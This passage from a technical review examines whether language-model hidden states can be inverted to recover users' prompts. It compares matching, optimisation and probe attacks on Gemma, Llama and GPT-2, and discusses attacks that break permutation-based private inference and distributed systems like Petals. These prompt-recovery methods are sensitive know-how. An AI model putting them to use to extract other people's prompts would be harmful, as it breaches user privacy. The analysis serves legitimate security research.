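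Even at the last layer, half the relative distance is about 0.5% of the norm, more than three times the error from rounding a state once to bfloat16. This is encouraging for matching, but rounding errors from earlier layers can add up to more than the error from one rounding. The real gap is also no larger than this, because 1,000 tokens form only about 500,000 pairs, while GPT-2's full vocabulary forms 1.26 billion. Since the figures are averages over prompts, some prefixes must have smaller gaps.

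The team also reports that layers with higher anisotropy have larger distances between candidates, with a correlation of 0.72 over the 12 layers, and suggests that anisotropy may even reinforce injectivity. Without the last layer, the correlation falls to 0.43, which is weak evidence given that it comes from 11 neighbouring layers of one model.

In a separate test, the team picked the ten prompts whose last-token states were closest to another prompt's, appended every vocabulary token to each, and compared the resulting states in GPT-2 Small and Gemma 3 1B. They found no collisions, and the charts show all distances well above the threshold.

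The paper reports more than 343 billion comparisons per model. Gemma 3's vocabulary of 262,144 tokens forms 34.4 billion pairs, or 344 billion over ten prompts if each token is compared only with others after the same prompt. The same count for GPT-2 is 12.6 billion, and pooling all ten prompts would raise it only to 126 billion, so the reported number can't be right for that model. The match for Gemma also suggests that the team didn't compare states across prompts. If so, the test directly measured the gap after ten prefixes, but it was less severe than it sounds. The prefixes were close to one another, which makes it hard to separate states for the same token after two different prefixes, but doesn't particularly make it hard to separate different tokens after the same prefix.

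### Quantised models and two inconsistencies

Quantisation stores a model's weights with fewer bits. This puts the model outside the theorem's assumptions, so experiments are needed to check whether prompts still have distinct states. Nikolaou and colleagues repeated the last-layer comparison with 8-bit integer weights (INT8) and 4-bit floating-point weights (FP4). They found no collisions and report that quantisation more than doubles the minimum distance.

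| Model | 32-bit | INT8 | FP4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 1.274 | 6.597 (5.2×) | 2.281 (1.8×) |
| Mistral 7B | 1.136 | 2.692 (2.4×) | 1.748 (1.5×) |
| Phi-4-mini | 8.780 | 20.956 (2.4×) | 18.368 (2.1×) |

By these figures, the claim is false for Llama and Mistral in FP4. The 32-bit figures also disagree with the last-layer minima in the main collision test, which were 0.620, 1.274 and 9.020. The value 1.274 is Mistral's in the collision test but Llama's in the 32-bit figures, and the team's inspection of close pairs also gives it for a Llama pair. A value was plausibly entered in the wrong row, although different samples of prompts could also produce different minima. With the collision test's minima as baselines, Llama's FP4 distance would be 3.7 times as large, but Mistral's would be only 1.4 times as large, still short of doubling. Nikolaou and colleagues first posted the paper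 in October 2025, and both inconsistencies remain in the March 2026 revision. The conflicting figures leave Llama's last-layer minimum uncertain by a factor of two, which is small compared with its growth since layer 1.

It is unclear why quantisation would increase the distances. FP4 has a smaller effect than INT8 in all three models, the opposite of what we would expect if coarser weights pushed states apart. The quantised models may have states with larger norms, but the relative distances needed to check this are missing.

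Larger distances between prompts after quantisation also don't show that matching tolerates quantisation error. Quantising the weights changes the model in the same way for every prompt, so an observer who runs the same quantised model can compute the candidates' states without any error from quantisation. An observer who has only the 32-bit version compares states from two different models. The noise is then the distance between the two models' states for the same text, which can't be inferred from the minimum distance between prompts within either model.

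## Matching candidate tokens to Gemma 2 and Llama 3.1 hidden states

How wide the gaps between candidate tokens need to be depends on how much numerical noise real computations produce. Thomas, Zahran and colleagues (2025), in *An Attack to Break Permutation-Based Private Third-Party Inference Schemes for LLMs*, tested whether the gaps are wide enough by recovering whole prompts from hidden states at six layers each of Gemma 2 and Llama 3.1. This is the second meaning of "invertible", matching under noise. The observer has the model's weights and the hidden states at every position of one layer.

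The team, from a company called Ritual, wanted to break three privacy schemes rather than study depth. The schemes let an outside company run a model for a user without reading the prompt. That outside company sees the hidden states, but in scrambled order. The team first tested its method on unscrambled states, and those results are the most useful for comparing layers.

### One token at a time

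Each state depends only on the tokens up to its position, so the team could search from left to right, one token at a time. With Gemma 2's vocabulary of 256,000 tokens, recovering a 50-token prompt takes at most 12.8 million trials, although about $10^{270}$ prompts of that length are possible. In a model like BERT, where every position attends to the whole text, the first state depends on all 50 tokens, so the observer couldn't check a guess for one token without guessing the others.

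The method needs the state at nearly every position. *Cascade* (Thomas, Zahran and colleagues) describes an observer who has only the states at positions 1, 3, 6 and 8. The first token is as easy to find as before, but the observer has to guess tokens two and three together, then four to six, then seven and eight. With Gemma's vocabulary, five unknown tokens in a row would take up to about $10^{27}$ trials. *Hidden No More* (Thomas, Zahran and colleagues, 2025), the conference version of the attack paper, proposes a defence that uses this weakness by giving each machine the states at only some of the positions.

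The search also becomes impractical if several tokens match at each step. Two matches at each of 50 positions would leave the observer with $2^{50}$, or about $10^{15}$, possible texts. The method can only succeed if nearly every state has a single match, so its success rate indicates how well a layer separates tokens.

### A threshold instead of equality

Numerical noise rules out a test for exact equality. One source is floating-point addition, whose result depends on the order in which numbers are added. In bfloat16, adding 1 to 256 gives 256, because the next larger number the format can represent is 258. Adding 1 to 256 twice therefore still gives 256, while adding 1 and 1 first and then adding the result to 256 gives 258. Graphics processors add many numbers in parallel, and the order can vary between runs. Thomas and colleagues also list hardware, random seeds, environment variables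 and leftover memory contents as sources of noise.

They therefore compare states by L1 distance, the sum of the absolute differences between coordinates, and accept a token if the distance is below a threshold. To save time, they use the model's next-token predictions to decide which candidates to try first, and stop at the first one they accept. If no token in the vocabulary qualifies, they take the closest.

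This search tried about 100 candidates per position on average, while trying Gemma's tokens in random order would have taken about 128,000 attempts. Storing the attention computations for the tokens already recovered made the search another 20 times faster. Together, these shortcuts reduced the time for a 50-token prompt from many hours to about two minutes.

Pal, Choi and colleagues explain in *Breaking Permutation Security in LLM Inference* that too high a threshold lets in several tokens, while too low a threshold may let in none. When no token falls within the threshold, the algorithm picks the closest one, so a low threshold mainly makes the search slower. For Gemma 2 27B, raising the threshold from 30 to 40 cut the average time for a 100-token prompt from 304 to 124 seconds. A high threshold makes the search less accurate, because it may stop at a wrong token before it reaches the right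 one. An observer with enough time could do without a threshold by trying the whole vocabulary and picking the closest token.

### Recovery at six layers

The team used the instruction-tuned versions of Gemma 2 2B (26 layers) and Llama 3.1 8B (32 layers), and took hidden states from layers 1, 6, 11, 16, 21 and 26. For each layer, they tuned the threshold on 50 prompts and tried to recover 1,000 others, each cut to at most 50 tokens. The prompts came from educational web pages collected after both models' training data ended, so neither model could have memorised them. A prompt counted as recovered only if every token was right.

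For Gemma, the method recovered all 1,000 prompts at every layer. For Llama, it recovered all of them at layers 1 to 16, 99.9% at layer 21 and 99.7% at layer 26. In smaller tests with prompts of over 200 tokens, it also recovered nearly all of them.

The decline in Llama consists of one failed prompt at layer 21 and three at layer 26. If all prompts had 50 tokens and errors were independent, three failures would mean about one error per 17,000 tokens. The difference between the models at layer 26 could be chance. If three failures fell at random among 2,000 prompts, half from each model, all three would be from the same model about a quarter of the time.

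Even the perfect scores don't show that the right token was always the closest in the vocabulary. The search usually stopped after about 100 candidates, so it never compared the observed state with those of most other tokens. It tested whether tokens to which the model gave a higher probability than the right one had states far enough from the observed state. Some rare tokens may have almost identical embeddings and much closer states, but the search would hardly ever reach them. In principle, a prompt containing such a token could be harder to recover than these results suggest.

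### Why a few prompts failed

Most errors involved characters the model rated unlikely, such as newlines and hyphens, or accidental repetitions such as "the price price was high". The search tried a more plausible token first and stopped because its distance was below the threshold. The correct token was usually closer, but the search never reached it. Grammatical repetitions such as "he had had an operation" caused no errors.

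The three-token toy model shows how this can happen. Suppose the true token is a, with state (3, 4), and noise moves the observed state to (3.1, 3.9). The L1 distance from the observed state is 0.2 to a and 1.8 to b, whose state is (4, 3). If the threshold is 2 and the model assigns b a higher probability than a, the search accepts b without trying a. Choosing the closest token would have recovered a, because the noise has a Euclidean length of 0.14, which is less than half the gap between the two states (0.71).

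The acceptance rule therefore causes part of the small late-layer loss in Llama. Thomas and colleagues write that searching the full vocabulary would avoid this kind of error completely but would take more computation. A full search avoids the error whenever the right token is closer than the wrong one, which they say is usually but not always the case. They don't report rerunning the failed prompts with a full search, so noise alone may have caused one or two of the failures.

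They also suggest tuning the threshold on more text. The 50 tuning prompts contain at most 2,500 tokens. At one error per 17,000 tokens, the chance of seeing even one such error during tuning was only about one in seven, so the threshold for layer 26 could easily have been too high without anyone noticing.

### How the threshold changes with depth

The attack paper reports the tuned thresholds but not the distances between candidates. Gemma 2 2B has 2,304 coordinates per state and Llama 3.1 8B has 4,096. The table gives each threshold both in full and divided by the number of coordinates.

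| Layer | Gemma: depth | Threshold | Per coordinate | Llama: depth | Threshold | Per coordinate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4% | 22.0 | 0.0095 | 3% | 0.6 | 0.00015 |
| 6 | 23% | 70.0 | 0.030 | 19% | 7.1 | 0.0017 |
| 11 | 42% | 204 | 0.089 | 34% | 18.3 | 0.0045 |
| 16 | 62% | 293 | 0.127 | 50% | 29.0 | 0.0071 |
| 21 | 81% | 400 | 0.174 | 66% | 76.0 | 0.019 |
| 26 | 100% | 318 | 0.138 | 81% | 156 | 0.038 |
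| 32 | – | – | – | 100% | 150 | 0.037 |

Thomas and colleagues suggest that thresholds rise because noise spreads as it passes through the layers. This is plausible, but the thresholds don't measure noise directly. A threshold works well anywhere between the usual noise and the distance to the nearest wrong candidate, and that range can be wide. When the team shuffled the positions but left each state unchanged, the kind of noise stayed the same and recovery was still close to 100%, but the tuned threshold for Llama's layer 26 was 29.6 instead of 156.

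Some of the threshold's increase comes from norm growth. Gemma's threshold grew 18-fold between layers 1 and 21, about as much as the 17-fold growth that an earlier study found in the norm of Gemma 2's mean state over the layers. Llama's threshold grew 260-fold between layers 1 and 26, far more than the 8.8-fold norm growth measured in a Llama model. The 260-fold figure is unreliable because the threshold at layer 1 is tiny, but the threshold still grew 22-fold from layer 6 onwards.

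The minimum distances that Nikolaou and colleagues found between prompts give a rough idea of why this matters. If the differences between two Llama states follow a bell curve, their L1 distance is about 51 times their Euclidean distance, so the thresholds at layers 1, 16 and 32 correspond to Euclidean distances of about 0.012, 0.57 and 2.9. Translation prompts that ended in different separators were at least 0.69, 1.63 and 4.20 apart at the first, middle and last layers. The threshold was therefore about 2% of the minimum distance at the first layer, 35% at the middle layer and 70% at the last. The texts and possibly the model versions differ, but this increase is consistent with all the errors occurring at layers 21 and 26. It is also consistent with the kind of error, since the closest last-layer pairs that Nikolaou and colleagues found typically differed only in newlines.

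The decrease at the last layer is hard to interpret. Thomas and colleagues noticed that in the tests with scrambled states, Gemma's threshold also fell by almost half at that layer, while Llama's more than doubled. They don't identify the cause. If they took the last states from Hugging Face's list, the final normalisation could have changed the states' scale, which would make the last row for each model not comparable with the others.

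### Comparing the two models

Comparing the models at the same layer number is misleading because layer 26 is the last layer of Gemma but only 81% of the way through Llama. At the same relative depth in Gemma, layer 21, the method recovered all 1,000 prompts, against 997 at layer 26 of Llama. The method also recovered every prompt at Gemma's last layer, but the paper doesn't report a recovery rate for Llama's last layer, so Llama's decline could continue, level off or reverse over its last six layers.

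The thresholds need a second correction, for width. L1 distance adds up one term per coordinate, so with equal noise per coordinate it is $4{,}096/2{,}304 = 1.78$ times as large in Llama as in Gemma. For example, an average error of 0.05 per coordinate gives a distance of 115 in Gemma and 205 in Llama. (Euclidean distance grows with the square root of the width, so its factor would be 1.33.) Width doesn't by itself make Llama harder to invert, because the distance to wrong candidates grows by the same factor if they also differ equally per coordinate. But using one model's threshold for the other would be a mistake, as would reading the raw thresholds as noise levels.

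Llama's thresholds are lower than Gemma's even though Llama is wider, and dividing by width makes the difference larger. At layer 26, Gemma's threshold is twice Llama's in total and 3.6 times Llama's per coordinate. At 81% depth in both models, it is 2.6 times Llama's in total and 4.6 times Llama's per coordinate.

Gemma's hidden states may have larger norms, which would make both the noise and the gaps larger, so greater noise alone doesn't show that its tokens are harder to recover. A fair comparison would divide the noise and the gap by the typical norm at each layer or, better, divide the gap by the noise. The paper includes neither the normalised values nor the ratio. Gemma 2's output normalisation might affect all of these quantities, but comparing it with Llama 3.1 can't isolate that effect because the models also differ in size, width and training data.

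### Disturbances that enter at the input

Ordinary numerical noise was too small to separate the layers clearly, so larger disturbances are more informative. The team tested several on Gemma 2 2B as possible defences. It added random noise with a standard deviation of 0.01 or 0.1 to each coordinate of the input embeddings, put a random vector before the prompt, or reduced the precision of the weights. It measured recovery with ROUGE-L, which is based on the longest sequence that two texts share in the same order, allowing gaps, and gives an exact copy a score of 1.

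| Layer | Embedding noise 0.01 | Embedding noise 0.1 | Random vector first | 4-bit weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.93 | 0.92 | 0.93 | 0.88 |
| 6 | 0.93 | 0.33 | 0.93 | 0.87 |
| 11 | 0.91 | 0.09 | 0.82 | 0.88 |
| 16 | 0.92 | 0.06 | 0.76 | 0.87 |
| 21 | 0.92 | 0.10 | 0.82 | 0.88 |
| 26 | 0.91 | 0.05 | 0.63 | 0.88 |

With the stronger embedding noise, matching still recovered most of the text from layer 1 but almost none from layer 11. This is the clearest effect of depth in the paper. At layer 1, attention has mixed the positions only once, so each hidden state still depends mostly on its own token's embedding. Later layers mix the noisy states across positions and process them again. The noise also cut the model's score on a general benchmark to 5.8% of its normal value, so the deep states came from a computation that no longer worked.

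The random vector had a similar but weaker effect. The observer doesn't know it is there and so tests every candidate with a slightly wrong prefix, an error that matters more once several layers of attention have spread it. The drop from layer 1 to layer 26 shows how much the deeper states depend on the right prefix, and is not evidence against matching when the prefix is known.

These disturbances change the input, while numerical noise arises throughout the computation. An observer with a faithful copy of the model and the full prefix doesn't encounter these disturbances. The scores also overstate how much any single state changes, because one wrong token makes the prefix wrong for every later match.

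With 4-bit weights, recovery was slightly worse but did not vary with depth. The paper doesn't specify whether the observer's copy of the model was also quantised. If it wasn't, the result means matching across the two versions works about as well in deep layers as in shallow ones. If it was, the loss must have come from extra numerical noise or the acceptance rule.

### How distinctive the sorted values are

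The scrambled-state tests add evidence about what distinguishes one hidden state from another. One test randomly reordered the coordinates of every state. An observer can then no longer compare two states coordinate by coordinate, but can still sort each state's values and compare the sorted lists. For example, (0.3, −0.5, 0.6, 0.1) and (0.6, −0.5, 0.1, 0.3) both become (−0.5, 0.1, 0.3, 0.6).

Sorting a hidden state's values discards their original order. In the toy model, it makes the states of a and b identical, because (3, 4) and (4, 3) contain the same two numbers. It also brings unrelated states much closer together. For two vectors of 4,096 values drawn from the same bell curve, sorting shortens the L1 distance about 40-fold on average.

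Recovery still succeeded for more than 99% of prompts in the earlier layers and dropped slightly in the later ones. When the team shuffled the positions as well, the recovery rate for Gemma ranged from 99.9% of prompts at layer 1 to 99.0% at layer 26. For Llama, it varied between 97.6% and 98.9% without a clear trend. Once the prefix is known, the values in a state are therefore nearly always enough to identify the token, even with no indication of which coordinate each value belongs to.

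Small errors reduce this distinctiveness, though. Embedding noise of 0.01 lowered the score for reordered coordinates to 0.07 or less at every layer, while ordinary matching still scored at least 0.91. With 8-bit weights, the score for reordered coordinates fell from 0.75 at layer 1 to 0.38 at layer 26, while the score for coordinates in their original order stayed close to 0.88 throughout. The paper's 4-bit scores for reordered coordinates are unusable because at four of the six layers they equal the scores for shuffled positions to four decimal places, which points to a copying error. In Gemma's deeper layers, matching on the sorted values alone therefore tolerates much less error than at layer 1, even though the full states remain about as easy to match.

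## Recovering an input by optimisation from shallow and deep layers

Matching may have to run more than 100,000 tokens through the model at each position. Optimisation avoids most of those trials by searching through continuous vectors and then converting the result into a token. Optimisation experiments test the third meaning of "invertible", whether a search can find the input with an acceptable amount of computing. In the studies below, the observer has the model's weights and the hidden states at every position of one layer. Accuracy often falls in deep layers, but several results show that a search can fail even when the states still determine the tokens.

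### From a vector to a token

Suppose the observer knows the prefix and wants the next token. Let $F(e)$ be the hidden state at the chosen layer when the vector $e$ takes the place of the unknown token's embedding. The search starts from some $e$ and measures how far the resulting state is from the observed state $h$:

$$L(e) = \tfrac12\lVert F(e) - h\rVert^2.$$

Gradient descent then moves $e$ in small steps, each in the direction that reduces $L$ fastest. When the mismatch is small enough or the steps run out, the observer looks for the token whose embedding is nearest to $e$.

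The search can reach any vector, including those between the rows of the embedding table, which has one row per token. The injectivity theorem covers only actual tokens, so a vector between rows may reproduce the observed state almost exactly without being close to the right token's embedding.

### How a search can fail when no information is lost

How fast the search moves depends on how strongly the state responds to changes in $e$. The Jacobian is the matrix of these responses:

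$$J_{ij} = \frac{\partial F_i}{\partial e_j}, \qquad F(e+\delta) \approx F(e) + J\delta.$$

The gradient of $L$ is $J^{\top}(F(e)-h)$. If the state barely responds when the input changes in some direction, the gradient in that direction is tiny and the search hardly moves along it. The condition number of $J$ is the ratio of its largest singular value to its smallest, which are the largest and smallest factors by which $J$ stretches a vector.

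In a two-coordinate model with $F(e) = (10e_1,\ 0.1e_2)$, the Jacobian has a strong direction, scaled by 10, and a weak direction, scaled by 0.1, so its condition number is 100. Token a has the embedding (1, 1) and token b has (1, 0). The observer sees the state of a, which is (10, 0.1), and starts the search at (0, 0). With a step size of 0.01, the first step leads to (1, 0.0001). This reduces the distance to the observed state by 99%, but the nearest token is still b. $e$ becomes closer to a only after about 6,900 more steps. A much larger step size doesn't help, because above 0.02 the search overshoots by more with each step in the strong direction.

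No information is missing here. Running tokens a and b through the model gives distances of 0 and 0.1, so matching finds a immediately if the noise is below 0.05.

A second layer with the same Jacobian would turn the factors into 100 and 0.01, and the search would need about 69 million steps to reach the same point. But if the second layer were strong where the first is weak, the factors would cancel and one step would be enough. Adding layers therefore makes the search harder only if their weak directions overlap. Adam, the optimiser most of these studies use, adapts the step size for each coordinate separately. It would solve this example quickly, but it helps less when a weak direction combines many coordinates.

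A search can also get stuck in a local minimum, where every small step increases the mismatch although a better solution exists elsewhere. Suppose a state has one coordinate, $F(e) = e^3 - 3e$, and three tokens have embeddings −1, 0 and 3. Their states are 2, 0 and 18, all distinct. If the observer sees 18 and starts the search at 0, small steps lead to −1 and stop there, because $F$ has a local peak at that point. The nearest token is then the wrong one, which the observer can tell from the remaining mismatch of 16. Applying $F$ twice gives a curve with eight turning points instead of two, which illustrates how additional nonlinear layers can create more places to get stuck.

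### Accuracy by layer in Llama 2

Dong, Meng and colleagues (2025) found in *Depth Gives a False Sense of Privacy* that they needed different methods for shallow and deep layers. Both methods adjust the vectors at all positions at once, unlike the left-to-right searches. In Llama 2 7B, that means about 258,000 unknowns for a 63-token prompt.

Embedding recovery, the method used for shallow layers, adjusts the input vectors directly. At layer 8 its gradients reached about $10^{12}$ in size, and the search tended to end at vectors unlike those of real tokens. Token basis selection, developed for deeper layers, builds each vector from 4,096 perpendicular basis vectors and passes the result through an arctangent, so that no coordinate can exceed 2.5 in size. Both methods have 4,096 unknowns per position, so the advantage of token basis selection can't come from having fewer.

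They tested both on 479 prompts of at most 63 tokens, using the chat version of Llama 2 7B, which has 32 layers. Token F1, which runs from 0 to 100, combines the share of recovered tokens that are right with the share of original tokens that the search found.

| Layer | Method | Prompts recovered exactly | Token F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | Embedding recovery | 52.6% | 88.2 |
| 8 | Embedding recovery | 6.1% | 87.9 |
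| 8 | Token basis selection | 48.2% | 82.6 |
| 16 | Token basis selection | 31.7% | 69.1 |
| 24 | Token basis selection | 27.4% | 75.3 |
| 32 | Token basis selection | 4.0% | 56.0 |

In Dong and colleagues' experiments, changing the method raised exact recovery at layer 8 from 6% to 48%. At layer 16, embedding recovery scored an F1 of 7.6 on 200 of the prompts, while token basis selection scored 69.1 on the full set. Both methods used hidden states from the same layer of the same model, so the difference came from the method. Dong and colleagues write that deep hidden states contain fewer features of the input text, but these results don't support that as an explanation for the failures.

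Layer 24 also has a higher F1 than layer 16. Anyone who has the states at layer 16 and the model's weights can compute the states at layer 24 by running the eight layers in between. Whatever a search can recover from layer 24 must therefore be recoverable from layer 16 too, so the lower F1 at layer 16 is a failure of the search. Progress at layer 16 stopped after 20,000 steps, while at layer 24 it continued until 30,000, but the team doesn't know why. The texts recovered from layer 16 contained many stray tokens from other languages, such as Russian and Korean.

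The decline from layer 2 to layer 32 is also hard to attribute to depth alone. The team used a step size ten times larger for the deeper layers to save time, but later found that smaller steps work better there. At layer 16, however, a smaller step size didn't improve the result, and they report no such check for layers 24 and 32. An older method, which searches over a weight for every token in the vocabulary, scored an F1 of zero at layer 2, so a badly posed search can fail even at a shallow layer.

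### Long prompts from the middle of Llama 3

In the paper's best-known result, token basis selection recovered a medical prompt of 4,112 tokens from the layer 16 states of Llama 3 8B, which also has 32 layers. The F1 was 86.88, which means roughly 540 tokens were wrong, although the paper calls the recovery nearly perfect.

This prompt was the longest in a set of 100 long prompts, 25 from each of four collections. With the best settings, the average F1 was 97.9 and 96.7 for the two medical collections and 92.1 and 94.5 for the two coding collections. Every recovered prompt contained at least one error. The wrong tokens were often near-synonyms of the correct ones, with similar embeddings. In one case the search returned "boyfriend" instead of "friend", and "friend" was the third-closest token to the vector it had found.

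These scores are far above the 69.1 for layer 16 of Llama 2, even though the prompts here are much longer. The models differ, but the optimisation settings matter about as much as depth. On one coding collection, cutting the step size to a fifth raised the F1 from 49.6 to 76.2 at the same layer of the same model, a gain nearly as large as the whole drop from layer 2 to layer 32 in Llama 2.

A deeper model wasn't harder to invert either. With the same settings, the F1 on mental-health prompts was 88.3 for the 80-layer Llama 3.3 70B and 78.5 for the 8B model, though the difference is less than two standard errors. One of the first four prompts on the larger model failed to converge and scored 72.9. The F1 on coding prompts was 98.9 at layer 14 of 28 in Qwen2.5 7B. The team suspects that bias terms in Qwen's attention make its states easier to invert, but they didn't test this.

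### Checking tokens during the search

SIPIT, the left-to-right algorithm by Nikolaou and colleagues, combines gradient descent with matching. After each step, it tests the untried token whose embedding is closest to the current vector and continues the search if that token doesn't match. Because it accepts only a matching token, a poor search direction makes it slower but not less accurate.

In a test on GPT-2 Small, which has 12 layers, SIPIT exactly recovered all 100 prompts of 20 tokens each. Ninety of the prompts were ordinary sentences and ten were random tokens. Recovery took 28 seconds on average, with a standard deviation of 36 seconds, so a few prompts must have taken much longer. Trying tokens in random order was just as accurate but took 3,890 seconds, about 139 times as long.

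In Llama 3.1 8B with 4-bit weights, the algorithm tried an average of 0.21% of the vocabulary, or about 270 candidates, per token. It again recovered all 50 prompts, each 10 tokens long.

They also timed SIPIT at each layer, on prompts of 20 to 200 tokens, and the time rose only slightly from the first layer to the last. This is surprising because testing a token at layer 12 takes twelve layers of computation, while testing one at layer 1 takes only one. They suggest that early layers need more steps and that deep layers hold richer information that shortens the search. If so, the search gets easier with depth, which is the opposite of what the accuracy figures for Llama 2 seem to show. A simpler possible explanation is that SIPIT ranks the whole vocabulary by distance from the current vector after each step, which takes the same time at every layer. If this ranking takes up most of the running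 time, the total would stay nearly flat even if the number of steps didn't change. Counting the steps at each layer would distinguish between the two explanations.

They also compared kinds of text. For 100-token prompts in GPT-2, recovery took an average of 146 seconds for text from the training data, 129 for Wikipedia and 107 for random tokens. They propose that states of natural text are more clustered, which makes the mismatch flatter and the gradient less informative. With 50 prompts of each kind and standard deviations of 92, 83 and 39 seconds, the difference between Wikipedia and random tokens is only 1.7 standard errors. The difference between training text and random tokens is clearer, at 2.8 standard errors.

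### More steps and a longer list of candidates

Słowikowski and Majewski (2026), in *Recovering Input Text from Hidden States*, changed the order of the two operations by completing the continuous search at each position before testing any tokens. Their method then takes a fixed number of tokens nearest to the final vector, runs them through the model, nearest first, and accepts the first whose state matches. If none matches, it takes the nearest token. They used the last layer of GPT-2 Small and 10-token prompts from a large web collection.

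| Maximum steps | Candidates tested | Prompts | Recovered exactly |
|---|---|---|---|
| 600 | 100 | 100 | 35.0% |
| 1,000 | 2,000 | 450 | 66.9% |
| 2,000 | 10,000 | 200 | 97.5% |

If errors at different positions were independent, the rise from 66.9% to 97.5% would correspond to per-token accuracy rising from 96% to 99.7%. Those two results come from different sets of prompts, but a comparison on the same 100 prompts gave a similar improvement, from 73% to 96%. The released version of SIPIT recovered all 100.

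The paper attributes the gain mainly to the longer candidate list, but the number of steps increased at the same time. In a separate test with the list fixed at 2,000 candidates, exact recovery rose from about 14% at 250 steps to 84% at 2,000 steps, so the extra steps may account for about half the gain. The longer list also makes the method more like exhaustive matching, since 10,000 candidates are about a fifth of GPT-2's vocabulary.

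This study used only the last layer, so it can't show how difficulty changes with depth. When the method recovered a prompt exactly, the chosen tokens reproduced the observed states with a total squared error of around $10^{-11}$. When it made a mistake, the error was about ten orders of magnitude larger by the end of the prompt. This made the wrong tokens easy to tell apart from the right ones, so the mistakes came from the method, not from missing information.

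### Are common words harder to recover?

Słowikowski and Majewski trace the failures to common function words and punctuation, such as "the", "and", "of" and the comma. They explain that these tokens lie in dense regions of the embedding table, where a tiny error in the final vector can make a neighbour the closest token. Rarer tokens, such as names and technical terms, have more space around them, and the method recovered them more reliably.

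The explanation is plausible, but the counts are weak evidence for it. Of 542 wrong tokens in the 450 prompts, 417 began with a space, as tokens at the start of a word usually do in GPT-2. Such tokens also make up most of ordinary English text, and common words are also frequent among the correct tokens. Showing that function words are harder to recover would require an error rate for each token.

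Most of the errors were probably also caused by earlier ones. The method recovered 66.9% of the prompts exactly and failed on about 149, which had 3.6 wrong tokens each on average. Only one wrong token per prompt can be the first, so at least 72% of the errors occurred after the prefix was already wrong. By then, even the right token would no longer reproduce the observed state.

A tiny error in the final vector also shouldn't matter when the method tests 2,000 candidates. At the first mistake in a prompt, the right token was usually among the closest to the final vector, so the candidates should have included it. The paper doesn't explain why the method still missed it. It may have already accepted a closer token whose state was within the tolerance, which would be more likely in a dense region. But the embedding table, whose density determines how accurate the search has to be, is the same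 whichever layer the observer has. The accuracy the search is likely to reach depends on that layer's Jacobian and local minima.

### What measured Jacobians show

Fernando and Guitchounts (2026), in *Dynamics of the Transformer Residual Stream*, computed the Jacobian of every layer in three models, using the last token's state in 1,000 Wikipedia samples. In Llama 3.1 8B (32 layers), the Jacobian's condition number was about $10^6$ in layers 1 to 5, between $10^2$ and $10^3$ in layers 6 to 20, and $10^5$ to $10^6$ in layers 21 to 32. OLMo 3 7B (32 layers) and Gemma 4 E4B (42 layers) showed similar patterns. The condition number is high in the early and late layers mainly because the smallest singular values are smaller there. The largest singular value stays fairly stable from the middle layers onwards.

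Real layers therefore have input directions along which a change barely affects the output, and this effect is weakest in the middle layers. About 98% of the eigenvalues of the averaged Jacobians came in complex pairs, which indicates that the layers rotate the state as well as stretch it. Rotation alone doesn't make a search harder, because it leaves distances unchanged.

To see how the layers combine, they multiplied the Jacobians from a given layer to the end of the network. They summarised each product by its effective rank, which is the effective number of directions $2^H$ from the entropy measurements, computed here from the product's squared singular values. The effective rank is about 436 for the last layer of Llama 3.1 8B alone and 6.7 for all 32 layers together. Over all layers, it is 5.9 in Gemma and about 42 in OLMo.

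Depth alone doesn't produce such a low effective rank. Before training, OLMo had the same architecture but an effective rank of about 326 over all layers. Alignment between neighbouring layers doesn't explain it either, since in Llama the directions one layer writes most strongly and the next reads most strongly overlapped no more than chance. The low rank depends on finer structure in the trained weights. When Fernando and Guitchounts removed the part of each Jacobian that its eigenvalues don't describe, Llama's effective rank rose from 7.1 to 45.4.

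Their conclusion that only about seven of Llama's 4,096 input directions survive to the end is too strong. In the two-coordinate example, the strong direction accounts for 99.99% of the total squared singular values, so the effective rank is 1.001, yet the state still determines both coordinates exactly. A low effective rank means that most directions are weak compared with a few strong ones, which makes a search slow and the result sensitive to noise, but the weak directions are still present. Matching recovered 99.7% of prompts from layer 26 of the instruction-tuned version of the same Llama model, so the differences between tokens are evidently still large enough to detect at that depth.

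The study provides only indirect evidence about why deep layers are harder to search. Recovering a token from layer 16 depends on the product of the Jacobians from the embedding up to layer 16, but the published products run from a given layer to the last. The two are the same only over the whole network, where the product's low effective rank agrees with the poor result that Dong and colleagues got at the last layer of a different Llama model. The calculation also ran each layer on a single token without its prefix, so it leaves out how attention to earlier tokens affects the layer's response.

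Conditioning explains the pattern across layers less well. Every search has to go back through the first few layers, which are among the worst conditioned, so if the condition number decided the outcome, recovery should already be difficult at layer 2. But embedding recovery did best there. One reason may be that the condition number describes only the weakest of 4,096 directions, and the differences between tokens may rarely lie along it. The well-conditioned middle layers should also add little difficulty, but in Llama 2 exact recovery fell from 48% to 32% between layers 8 and 16. Local minima could explain this drop, but they can't be detected from a Jacobian, which describes the response only near one point.

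## Reading tokens with probes and trained decoders

Matching and optimisation run the model on possible inputs until one reproduces the observed state. With probes and decoders, the observer instead collects states and the tokens or texts that produced them, trains a probe or decoder on these pairs, and applies it to new states without knowing the prefix. Most of these experiments test the fourth meaning of "invertible", whether a simple classifier can identify a token from its state. Others try to recover the whole text from a single state, and they rank early and late layers in the opposite order.

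### What each reader assumes

The simplest way to read a token from a hidden state needs no training. It compares the state with every row of the model's embedding table and picks the token whose row is closest or, in a common variant, has the largest dot product with the state. This works only while the state still points roughly towards the token's own row.

A linear probe can use any direction learned in training, not just the embedding's. But if it reads two states as "cat", it also reads every state on the straight line between them as "cat", because its scores are linear functions of the state, so the token that scores highest at both ends also scores highest at every point between them. In the toy example with two prefixes, the two states of a, (3, 4) and (4.01, 3), have the same midpoint as the two states of b, (4, 3) and (3.01, 4). No linear probe can read all four states correctly,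 because it would have to read that midpoint as both a and b.

A classifier with several layers can learn regions of almost any shape, so it can tell tokens apart as long as their hidden states don't overlap when the context varies. But it needs enough examples to learn where each region lies.

The last kind of reader is a verbaliser, a language model trained to describe a state in words. An adapter converts the state into vectors that replace word embeddings in the verbaliser's input. This method doesn't require states for the same token to cluster together. However, the verbaliser can write plausible text even when it has extracted very little from the state.

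### A classifier at early and late layers

In *Prompt Inference Attack on Distributed Large Language Model Inference Frameworks*, Luo, Yu and Xiao (2025) studied systems such as Petals, in which volunteers each run some of a model's layers. A volunteer receives other users' states from the preceding layers and can collect training examples by sending their own text through the system. The researchers trained a six-layer classifier on such examples. It classifies each state separately, so a mistake on one token doesn't affect later ones.

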